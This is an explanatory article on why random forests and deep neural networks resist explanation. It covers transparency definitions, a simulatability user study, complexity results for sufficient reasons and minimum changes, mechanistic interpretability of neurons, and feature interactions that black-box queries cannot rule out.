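# Why black-box models such as deep neural networks and random forests resist explanation, and what post-hoc explainers can and cannot show

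## What makes a model a black box or a white box

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case, called features, and estimates something not yet known. For example, a bank can enter an applicant's income, debts and age to get a probability of default, and a hospital can enter a scan to get a probability of cancer. The function also contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts them using past cases with known outcomes until the model's predictions are close to those outcomes. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and a computer can apply the function to any new case.

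Some of these functions are simple enough that a person can see how they produce a prediction. Researchers call these models white boxes and the others black boxes. The difference matters most to the people affected by the predictions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant may want the reasons in order to apply again with a better case or to contest a false premise. The two labels cover several different properties, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the common kinds of model work.

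### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the features and the w's are the parameters, or weights. Each weight is how much the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit. When the outcome is yes or no, a variant called logistic regression passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability between 0 and 1.

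A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. The user starts at the top, follows the branch that fits the case, and stops at a leaf, where the prediction stands. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a model of three rules, which an algorithm found in data, for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. Drawn as a tree, it has three tests:

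1. Is the person a man aged 18 to 20? If so, predict arrest. If not, go on.
2. Is the person aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences? If so, predict arrest. If not, go on.
3. Does the person have more than three prior offences? If so, predict arrest. If not, predict no arrest.

For a woman of 22 with two prior offences, the first test fails and the second succeeds, so the model predicts arrest. Those two tests are the entire computation. The same few lines show what would have changed the prediction. With one prior offence instead of two, or at 24, she would fail all three tests and the model would predict no arrest. Being a man would have made no difference at 22.

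A random forest consists of many such trees, often hundreds. The training algorithm grows each tree on a different random sample of the records, usually with a random choice of features at each test. The forest's prediction is the average or the majority vote of its trees. Anyone can trace a single tree, but the forest's prediction combines hundreds of paths, each through a different set of tests. Leo Breiman, who devised the method, gave single trees top marks for interpretability and forests a failing grade.

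A neural network chains together layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear model does, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) prints a very small network as a worksheet, with two features, a = −85 and b = −17. The first neuron computes −85 × −2.42 + −17 × 0 + 0.84 = 206.54. The second gives 16.42, and the third gives −112.91, which becomes 0. Three more neurons use those results to compute −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, which all become 0. This leaves only the last unit's constant, −4.78, which an S-shaped curve turns into a probability of about 0.01, so the network's answer is no.

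Every line of the worksheet is school arithmetic. Yet the intermediate number 206.54 does not stand for anything with a name, and it is hard to tell from the worksheet which inputs would have produced a yes. Large language models have the same basic components in far greater numbers, with billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

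### Too complicated, or secret

A black-box model is a model whose path from input to prediction a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. A white-box model is one whose own form shows a person how it reaches its predictions. (Some authors write "glass-box" or "inherently interpretable".)

Rudin treats complexity and secrecy as different obstacles to understanding a model. Outsiders can try to analyse the parts of a complicated public model because they at least know its features and the form of its function. With a simple proprietary model, they may have none of this information and may even lack query access, the ability to feed the model inputs and see its outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Computing its score takes more than 130 factors and the formula is proprietary,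 but Rudin cites evidence that the formula itself is not complicated. Vendors also have a reason to make a very short secret formula longer, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a short one.

Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not reduce its complexity. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone can now download the weights, but reading them at one per second would take about 32,000 years and would not explain the model's outputs. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose code is open to full inspection and determines every output, though in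 practice nobody can predict those outputs. The weights are also only a fraction of the information that full accountability requires, according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

Publishing the weights is still useful because researchers can study them. The interpretability company Goodfire studied a language model with 67 million parameters, about 1/15,000 the size of Mistral's. It split the model's weight matrices into simpler pieces and identified some of the algorithms those pieces carry out.

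The same distinction has come up in European law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the assessment worked. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a national rule may not block all access to such information to protect trade secrets. The firm must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also held that communicating an algorithm is not, by itself, a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step description fails for the same reason. The Court suggested telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result.

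### What it takes to follow a model

Lipton found that writers who called a model transparent could mean any of three things. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense separately. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but there is no such guarantee in advance for deep networks.

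A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton points out that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, and these combinations of raw measurements mean little to anyone. The model's training is then well understood even though its parts are not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), nevertheless treats the three as nested levels, so that every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output rather than to training, so any model with a clear procedure qualifies. Calling a model "algorithmically transparent" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the term refers to the training algorithm or to the procedure that produces the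 output.

Simulatability has the advantage that an experimenter can test it. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, gave each of them a tree, a logistic regression and a small network, and asked them to work out the yes-or-no output by hand. They then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, this time without blanks for redoing the sums. The models had between two and five features, with letters for names so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge. Guessing would have scored 50% on either task. Among the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had really tried, the results were:

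| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Participants could work through the network's calculations about as well as the logistic regression's, but they could not then tell what output a nearby input would produce. That is a good reason not to equate following a model's steps with understanding it. It is less certain how far the result generalizes, because the networks were very small and the study cannot separate the effect of being a network from the effect of requiring more operations. Participants had particular trouble with models that needed more than about 100 operations, and only the networks needed that many.

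### Hard cases

The usual practice is to sort models by family. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the convention of treating decision trees and linear regression as transparent, and random forests and deep learning as opaque. Octavio Loyola-González drew the line more strictly in *Black-Box vs. White-Box* (2019), where white boxes are models that give their results as patterns, rules or trees, in language close to an expert's own. He classed nearest neighbours and Bayesian networks as black boxes, along with neural networks. Both classifications work well enough for typical models but less well for borderline ones.

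A person can trace any one prediction of a balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves in a minute, because it takes only twelve tests, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Rudin describes a credit model in which this difference is useful. The model might contain hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, but the bank needs to show a refused applicant only the condition that applied, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. That condition fully explains the refusal, but an applicant who fixes it may still be refused because of another.

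A linear model with ten thousand features has the opposite problem. A single prediction takes ten thousand multiplications, too many for a person to work through, and Lipton concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent. That is right if transparency means simulatability. But in the linear model, unlike the small network, raising one feature by one unit always changes the sum by that feature's weight, whatever the other 9,999 values are. The question that Slack's participants could not answer is therefore easy to answer for this model. Interpreting the weight is harder. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also contains features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

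A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a small table at each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. A doctor could check a table that relates smoking to bronchitis without knowing anything about the rest of the network. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists such networks among the models that the literature regards as inherently transparent, which contradicts Loyola-González. Size explains much of the disagreement. A patient person can do the calculations for a network of five variables by hand. A network of several hundred is still decomposable, because each table is clear by itself, but it is far from simulatable, because one piece of evidence can affect a distant variable along many routes at once and the reader needs software to find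 the combined effect.

Nearest neighbours is a stranger case because the model is just the stored data, so there is almost nothing to read. For a new case, the computer finds a small number k of the most similar records and predicts their most common outcome. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count this as transparent and compare it to the way people decide from past experience. They add that it becomes less transparent if k is large, the features are complex or the measure of similarity is elaborate. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) is more sceptical, arguing that people can picture the method with up to three features but often cannot simulate it in practice. In such cases, Loyola-González is partly right to call the method a black box. A clerk with fifty features per record can see which five past customers the computer picked, but cannot easily see why those five counted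 as the closest. Calling the method a black box in general still goes too far, since with two or three familiar features the neighbours give a good reason for the prediction.

Finally, suppose a company keeps Rudin's three-line rule secret. The rule is then a complete black box to the people it judges, though it is fully a white box to the company. Publishing the rule on a single page would make it a white box to those people too, but no single page could do the same for Mistral Large 4.

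A neural network can also be simple enough to count as a white box. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class a network of one neuron as simulatable, and they have to, since it is a linear model followed by a nonlinear function. Experts also disagree about random forests. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues find that forests fail at every level of transparency. Gambhir and colleagues, who warn that their ranking is subjective, rate ensembles of trees as "somewhat interpretable", reasoning that their design lets a person see how each input determines the output. That reasoning holds for one small tree but is hard to credit for five hundred deep ones.

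### A matter of degree, and of who is reading

Readability varies continuously because size, features and access do. Researchers can also change a network's readability on purpose. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, researchers trained language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others, hoping this would make the models easier to understand.

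Whether a model counts as a white box depends on the reader as well as the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that a logistic regression is transparent to a statistician but may need extra charts before a lay audience can use it. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given the same information as natural frequencies, such as "3 in 100".

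*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formally defines interpretability in relation to a user. A model is interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the input first and letting the user work out the answer. If the two answers agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. The definition allows interpretability to vary by degree and from person to person, but nobody can check it by trying every possible input. An image of just 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. The field has not settled on this or any other definition, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

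"White box" is best understood as meaning transparent enough for a particular reader and purpose. A judge checking one risk score, an engineer looking for faults across all inputs and a customer who wants to know what to change next time could each reasonably rate the same model's transparency differently.

### Models that explain themselves, and post-hoc explainers

When people cannot understand how a model works, they can replace it with one they can read, which may or may not predict as well. They can also keep the black box and add a post-hoc explainer, a separate method for describing the finished model's behaviour. The description may be a chart, a simpler model that imitates the original, a list of similar cases or a score for each feature. Some explainers need access to the model's internals, but many need only query access, so they can be used on secret models as well as complicated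 ones if the owner allows the queries.

Lipton sees an advantage in this because the user gives up no predictive performance. He also compares such explanations to the reasons people give for their decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions themselves. With the three-rule tree, the reason for the 22-year-old's prediction is the computation itself, so it is always accurate about the computation, even if the prediction is wrong. A post-hoc explanation, like the reasons people give, is separate from the process it describes. It can be false even when the model is right, or true of most cases but false of the one at hand. Rudin points out that anyone looking for a fault must then troubleshoot two models instead of one.

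## Why random forests and deep networks resist explanation

A person can follow each part of a random forest or deep network individually, but the way the parts combine makes the whole model hard to explain. This is easiest to see in a forest, because each part is a decision tree, a small white-box model.

### From one tree to a hundred

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. For a project on delays in criminal cases, Breiman had grown a large tree from Colorado court records and explained it to the state's judges. One split in the tree was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. As he left, he overheard one judge tell another that he had known District N's judges were dragging their feet.

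A forest might have 50 or 100 trees, and Breiman thought that tracing a vote back through 100 of them was a "Herculean task".

A tree with ten tests on every path has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, so it divides the space of possible inputs into 1,024 boxes, each with one prediction. Another tree in the forest divides the same space along different lines. The forest's vote can change wherever any tree's vote changes, so its regions are the overlaps between the boxes of different trees. Suppose one tree splits loan applicants at age 40, another at an income of €30,000, and another at age 60. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Two are impossible because nobody is both under 40 and over 60, which leaves six regions.

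A hundred trees of depth 10 have 102,400 leaves, but there are 1,024¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Most of these combinations contain contradictory tests, as in the small example. Counting the forest's 102,300 tests gives a tighter limit. If the data have ten numerical features and the tests are split evenly among them, they divide each feature into 10,231 intervals, which allows at most 10,231¹⁰ regions, or about 10⁴⁰. Real forests have fewer, because trees reuse cut-points and many branches stop early. Still, nobody could write out the table, and a million training records would occupy at most a million of its rows.

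A single prediction can be described exactly, but the description is far too narrow to be useful. The case passes through only ten tests in each tree, or 1,000 in all. Each test on a numerical feature sets an upper or a lower limit, and only the tightest limits matter, so with ten features at most twenty numbers define the applicant's region: age between 41 and 42, income between €30,120 and €30,180, and so on. Everyone inside those limits gets the same prediction. The limits do not show whether an income of €31,000 would have helped, or whether income mattered at all. Finding out would require checking the neighbouring regions, and there are too many to check one by one.

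### Sufficient reasons and minimum changes

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a precise definition of "hard to explain". They chose a few exact questions about a prediction and worked out how much computation it takes to answer them for each kind of model.

One question is about sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the three-test tree for predicting arrest, the 22-year-old woman's age and her two prior offences are a sufficient reason, because at that age her sex makes no difference. Another question is about the minimum change, the smallest number of features that would have to be different for the prediction to change. For her the number is one, since having one prior offence instead of two would change the prediction.

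Both ideas carry over to forests. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a forest of three small trees that predicts heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 goes by the arteries if circulation is good, and by chest pain if circulation is poor.

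Suppose a patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease. Blocked arteries and chest pain together are a sufficient reason for this prediction. With both present, tree 1 votes yes, and so does tree 3, which checks the arteries if circulation is good and chest pain if it is poor. Those two votes are a majority, whatever the patient weighs. The minimum change is again one feature. If the arteries were clear, tree 1 would vote no and the forest would no longer predict heart disease.

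If the same patient were heavier, with a weight of 80, tree 2 would vote yes, and clear arteries would no longer change the prediction. The effect of the arteries therefore depends on the patient's weight, even though no tree tests both. This interaction comes from combining the trees' votes, so someone who read the three trees separately could easily miss it.

Barceló and colleagues also ask how many combinations of the remaining features lead to a yes when some features are fixed. Suppose a doctor knows only that the patient has chest pain. That leaves eight combinations of arteries, circulation and weight above or below 75, and the forest predicts heart disease for five of them.

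### How fast the work grows

Checking the sufficient reason by brute force would take four cases, one for each combination of good or poor circulation and high or low weight. With 40 undecided yes-or-no features, it would take about a trillion. For a single tree, the computer can instead follow every branch that agrees with the fixed values and check whether all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves. This shortcut doesn't work for a forest, because a contrary leaf in one tree can change the forest's prediction only if enough other trees can reach contrary leaves for the same patient.

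Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with their size:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. These count as easy.
- **NP-complete** problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponentially long to find. A large sudoku is like this. For **coNP-complete** problems it is a counterexample that is easy to check and hard to find.
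- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete** problems are probably harder still, even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.
- **#P-complete** problems ask for the number of solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale to compare single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. The table shows these results next to those of Barceló and colleagues for neural networks.

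| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter the prediction? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
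| How many combinations give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features, is also easy for one tree but #P-hard for a forest.

On these questions, forests are about as bad as neural networks. Single decision trees and linear models can also be hard to explain, despite their reputation. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for one decision tree. It is easy for a linear model, because each feature raises or lowers the total by a known amount and the computer only has to take the features with the largest effects first. Counting is easy for the tree and hard for the linear model, although Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly get a good approximation for a linear model and, under standard assumptions, cannot for a network.

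Izza and Marques-Silva's proof uses majority voting to turn any rulebook into a random forest. The rulebook has n rules, and a case counts as a yes if it meets all the conditions of any one rule. Each rule becomes a tree that votes yes exactly when a case meets that rule, and another n − 1 trees always vote yes. The forest has 2n − 1 trees and needs n votes for a majority, so one satisfied rule is enough for a yes. A fast way to check sufficient reasons in every forest would therefore also be a fast way to check whether a rulebook covers every possible case, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

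This also explains why making the trees smaller does not help. Bassan and colleagues proved that all these questions stay hard even if every model in the ensemble is below some fixed size. Rulebooks with three conditions per rule are already hard to check, and the matching trees need only three tests each. Trees with a single test are an exception, because each depends on one feature and the computer can look for the most damaging value of each feature separately.

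Explaining a combination of linear models can become computationally hard with only two models. Bassan and colleagues' proof relies on the subset-sum problem, the problem of determining whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. In a simple version of the argument, each yes-or-no feature determines whether one number counts towards the total. One linear model votes yes if the total is above the target, and the other votes yes if it is below. If one yes is enough, the pair gives a no only when the total equals the target, so finding out whether it can ever give a no means solving the subset-sum problem. That problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so a computer could easily handle a pair of models with weights of two or three digits.

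Reducing the number of trees does help. If the number is fixed, a computer can go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and answer every question in the table in polynomial time except the one about the shortest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. The number has to be very small, though. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have about a billion combinations, which is feasible to search, but ten have about 10³⁰, which is too many.

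### What the worst case leaves open

If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no method can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. Typical instances may still be easy, and finding a sufficient reason for a forest's prediction often is. Izza and Marques-Silva translated forests into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. They used 32 public datasets with between 4 and 64 features, and trained forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8. On a laptop, the average time to find a sufficient reason was under a second for all but three of the datasets. No feature could be dropped from these reasons, but they were not necessarily the shortest ones, which are harder to find. The experiment shows that exact explanations can be computed for at least some forests of ordinary size.

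Even when a computer can find the answer, it may not help a person. A sufficient reason may list thirty features. It has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no real patient has, so some features may be on the list only to rule out impossible patients. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that it depends on which questions one picks. The measure can rate a model as more or less interpretable than people find it. The networks in Slack and colleagues' experiment had two to five inputs, so a computer could answer every question in the table instantly, yet participants did no better than guessing when an input changed slightly. People read small trees easily, although finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees in general.

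The results establish that no method can quickly produce a short, exact explanation of the predictions for every large forest. Any method that runs quickly on all forests must therefore sacrifice exactness, brevity, or both.

### Layer upon layer

A deep network has regions too, but they are harder to describe. In the earlier worked example, each of the six neurons was either on, passing on a number, or off, replacing it with zero. For any given on-off pattern, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. Six neurons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so the network consists of at most 64 linear models, each applying in its own region. A network with 1,000 such neurons allows up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, the same as the number of leaf combinations in the forest of 100 trees. Again, many of them can never occur.

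Each test in a decision tree involves one feature, so a forest's regions are boxes, and a pair of limits per feature describes each one. A neuron in a deep network switches on or off according to a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, which are themselves computed from sums and switches. The boundaries of the network's regions therefore run at an angle through all the features at once, and a pair of limits per feature can no longer describe a region.

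Barceló and colleagues' hardness proofs for networks use the fact that neurons can easily compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) gives 1 only if both are 1. With these two operations, a network can copy any logical circuit in a few layers, so every question that is hard for circuits is hard for networks. To test whether depth matters, they used a finer scale of difficulty. On that scale, finding a minimum change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits. This result depends on an unproved assumption about the scale, and it does not show that every extra layer makes a network harder to explain. Combining several networks into an ensemble adds no further difficulty of this kind, as Bassan and colleagues point out, because a computer can quickly merge them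 into one larger network.

Images and text pose a more basic problem because their input features mean little by themselves. A sufficient reason for the classification "cat" would be a list of pixels. People would rather have an explanation in terms of ears and whiskers, and if the network represents such parts, it must do so somewhere in its neurons.

A network can spread a concept over several neurons instead of giving each concept its own neuron. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Suppose there are four neurons, and a pair of active neurons marks each concept: 1 and 2 for dogs, 2 and 3 for cars, 3 and 4 for trees. Four neurons make six pairs, so they can mark six concepts, but no single neuron stands for dogs, and neuron 2 is active for both dogs and cars. A neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image model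 InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to explain such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts.

Researchers initially found few interpretable neurons in language models. In 2023, a team at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their loosest measure.

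### Opening the network

One objection is that a network's workings aren't hidden. Anyone with the weights can look at every neuron, switch it off and see what happens, which nobody can do with a brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's components to work out what the network computes.

For some years its main approach was to first untangle what the neurons represent. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. It then traced individual steps of the computation on chosen prompts and drew them as a graph. The graphs describe the replacement, so they describe the original only as far as the two work the same way.

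In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish the superposition view, proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the untangling was mostly unnecessary. He attributes the tangled neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in the model's design. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, Cammarata finds that a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs often developed from a single job during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

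He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives firmer numbers for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its prediction for any one input depends mostly on a small share of the neurons. The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would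 activate the neuron. Replacing removed neurons with activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

These are large gains on 1.7%, but the 95% comes from comparisons with random text, and it is much easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from a passage about Utah. The 73% applies where neurons fire strongly. Some neurons remain polysemantic, and the descriptions do not cover the attention layers, which move information between words. Cammarata and Tigges both work at Goodfire, but some support comes from elsewhere. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits traced through ordinary neurons are about as sparse as those traced through specially learned units.

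*Media Monitor* also reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A researcher can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what the model does with them.

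Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand a whole network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their group at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching and tracing misbehaviour in current models, because he says safety work needs such tools now. He does not say that full understanding is impossible, but it is no longer the team's main focus.

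Every test in a random forest is already readable, so its components have the complete coverage that neuron researchers are working towards, yet Breiman still gave forests an F for interpretability. Similarly, if researchers could describe every neuron in a network, they would still have to work out how the neurons interact. The 92.2% in Tigges and colleagues' results may therefore be the more hopeful sign. If only a small share of the neurons matters for a given input, tracing how those few combine could be much easier than the worst case suggests, just as explaining Izza and Marques-Silva's forests was.

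## Why a pattern may hold only for certain inputs and outcomes

Nobody can write out a large forest or network in full, so people look for patterns in its predictions, such as "a higher income raises the chance of approval". Some patterns hold for every input, but others hold only when another feature has a certain value, or only for one of the possible outcomes. It is often hard to tell from the predictions alone which kind a pattern is.

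### Additive models and interactions

An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results:

prediction = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

A linear model is the simplest additive model because each of its functions just multiplies one feature by a weight. An additive model can also use curved functions, as in x₁² + x₂. Moving x₁ from −1 to 0 lowers this model's prediction by 1, and moving it from 0 to 1 raises it by 1. The model is additive because both changes are the same whatever the value of x₂.

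In an interaction, the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, use a small function with three features to illustrate this:

- If x₃ is at least 0, f = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂.
- If x₃ is below 0, f = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂.

Each feature varies independently between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. When x₃ is at least 0, the two x₂ terms add up to +5x₂, so f rises by 5 for each unit increase in x₂. When x₃ is below 0, f falls by the same amount. The statement "increasing x₂ raises the prediction" therefore holds only when x₃ is at least 0. Because each case covers half of the space, the two slopes average to zero, and a method that reported only the average effect would make x₂ appear to have no effect.

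Raising x₁ by one unit adds 0.2 to f for every input, because x₁ doesn't interact with the other features. Moving x₃ from just below zero to zero changes f by 10x₂, which is +6 if x₂ is 0.6 and −6 if x₂ is −0.6.

Some interactions change only the size of an effect. Because logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve, raising the weighted sum by 1 can move the probability from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%, depending on the other features. The probability always rises, so a statement about the direction of the effect holds whatever the other features are.

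A feature's effect can also reverse direction in models of real data. Goldstein's team trained a black-box model on 156 patients with depression who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the model predicted about the same result for both treatments. For individual patients, switching treatment changed the predicted depression score by up to 3 points in either direction, a spread of almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. Because the data included so few patients and 37 other features, these results are better evidence of how the model behaves than of how well the treatments work.

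In a neural network trained on 5,000 Portuguese white wines, a higher pH raised the predicted quality of wines high in alcohol and mostly lowered it for the others. In a random forest for Boston house prices, older housing raised the predicted price in areas where homes had many rooms and lowered it where they had few.

### What queries can establish

These reversals are easy to find once someone knows where to look. The difficulty is ruling them out, and the argument that outputs alone cannot do so has four steps:

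1. Queries show a model's output at a finite number of inputs.
2. Many different functions match those outputs and differ elsewhere.
3. To conclude that a pattern holds for every input, an analyst therefore needs some knowledge of the model's form.
4. A white-box model displays its form, and a black box does not.

It follows that a pattern in a black box's outputs may hold only for inputs like the ones someone has tried.

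The example function illustrates the first two steps. Suppose someone alters f inside a cube that spans a twentieth of each feature's range. The cube takes up 1/8,000 of the space, so there is an 88% chance that 1,000 random queries all miss it. If they do, anyone who saw only those outputs could not tell the altered function from the original.

Queries are much better at refuting a general claim than at proving one. With x₁ at 0 and x₃ at 0.4, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 takes f from 2.5 to 3. With x₃ at −0.4, the same change takes f from −2.5 to −3. These four queries prove that f is not additive. But a thousand such comparisons that showed no interaction would not rule one out elsewhere.

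A model with 30 yes-or-no features shows how much the third step matters. The features have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. If the analyst knows that the model is additive, they can work out its output for every combination from 31 queries, one with every feature set to "no" and 30 that each switch a single feature to "yes". If they know only that interactions involve at most two features, they also have to switch each pair to "yes", which brings the total to 466 queries. If they know nothing about the model's form, they can't deduce the output for any combination from the outputs for others.

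Anyone reading the formula for f can see that x₃ determines the direction of x₂'s effect, but someone who can only query f would have to discover this by varying both features.

Training data cover even less of the input space than queries can. A set of 10,000 records contains at most 10,000 of the 1.07 billion combinations, or less than 0.001%. The model still gives a prediction for every other combination, but there is no record to check it against.

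The analyst can also query the model on inputs that are not in the records. At a million queries per second, a computer could try all 1.07 billion combinations in 18 minutes, and the argument would no longer apply. With 60 features, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. Features that can take many values, such as age or income, increase the number of combinations further.

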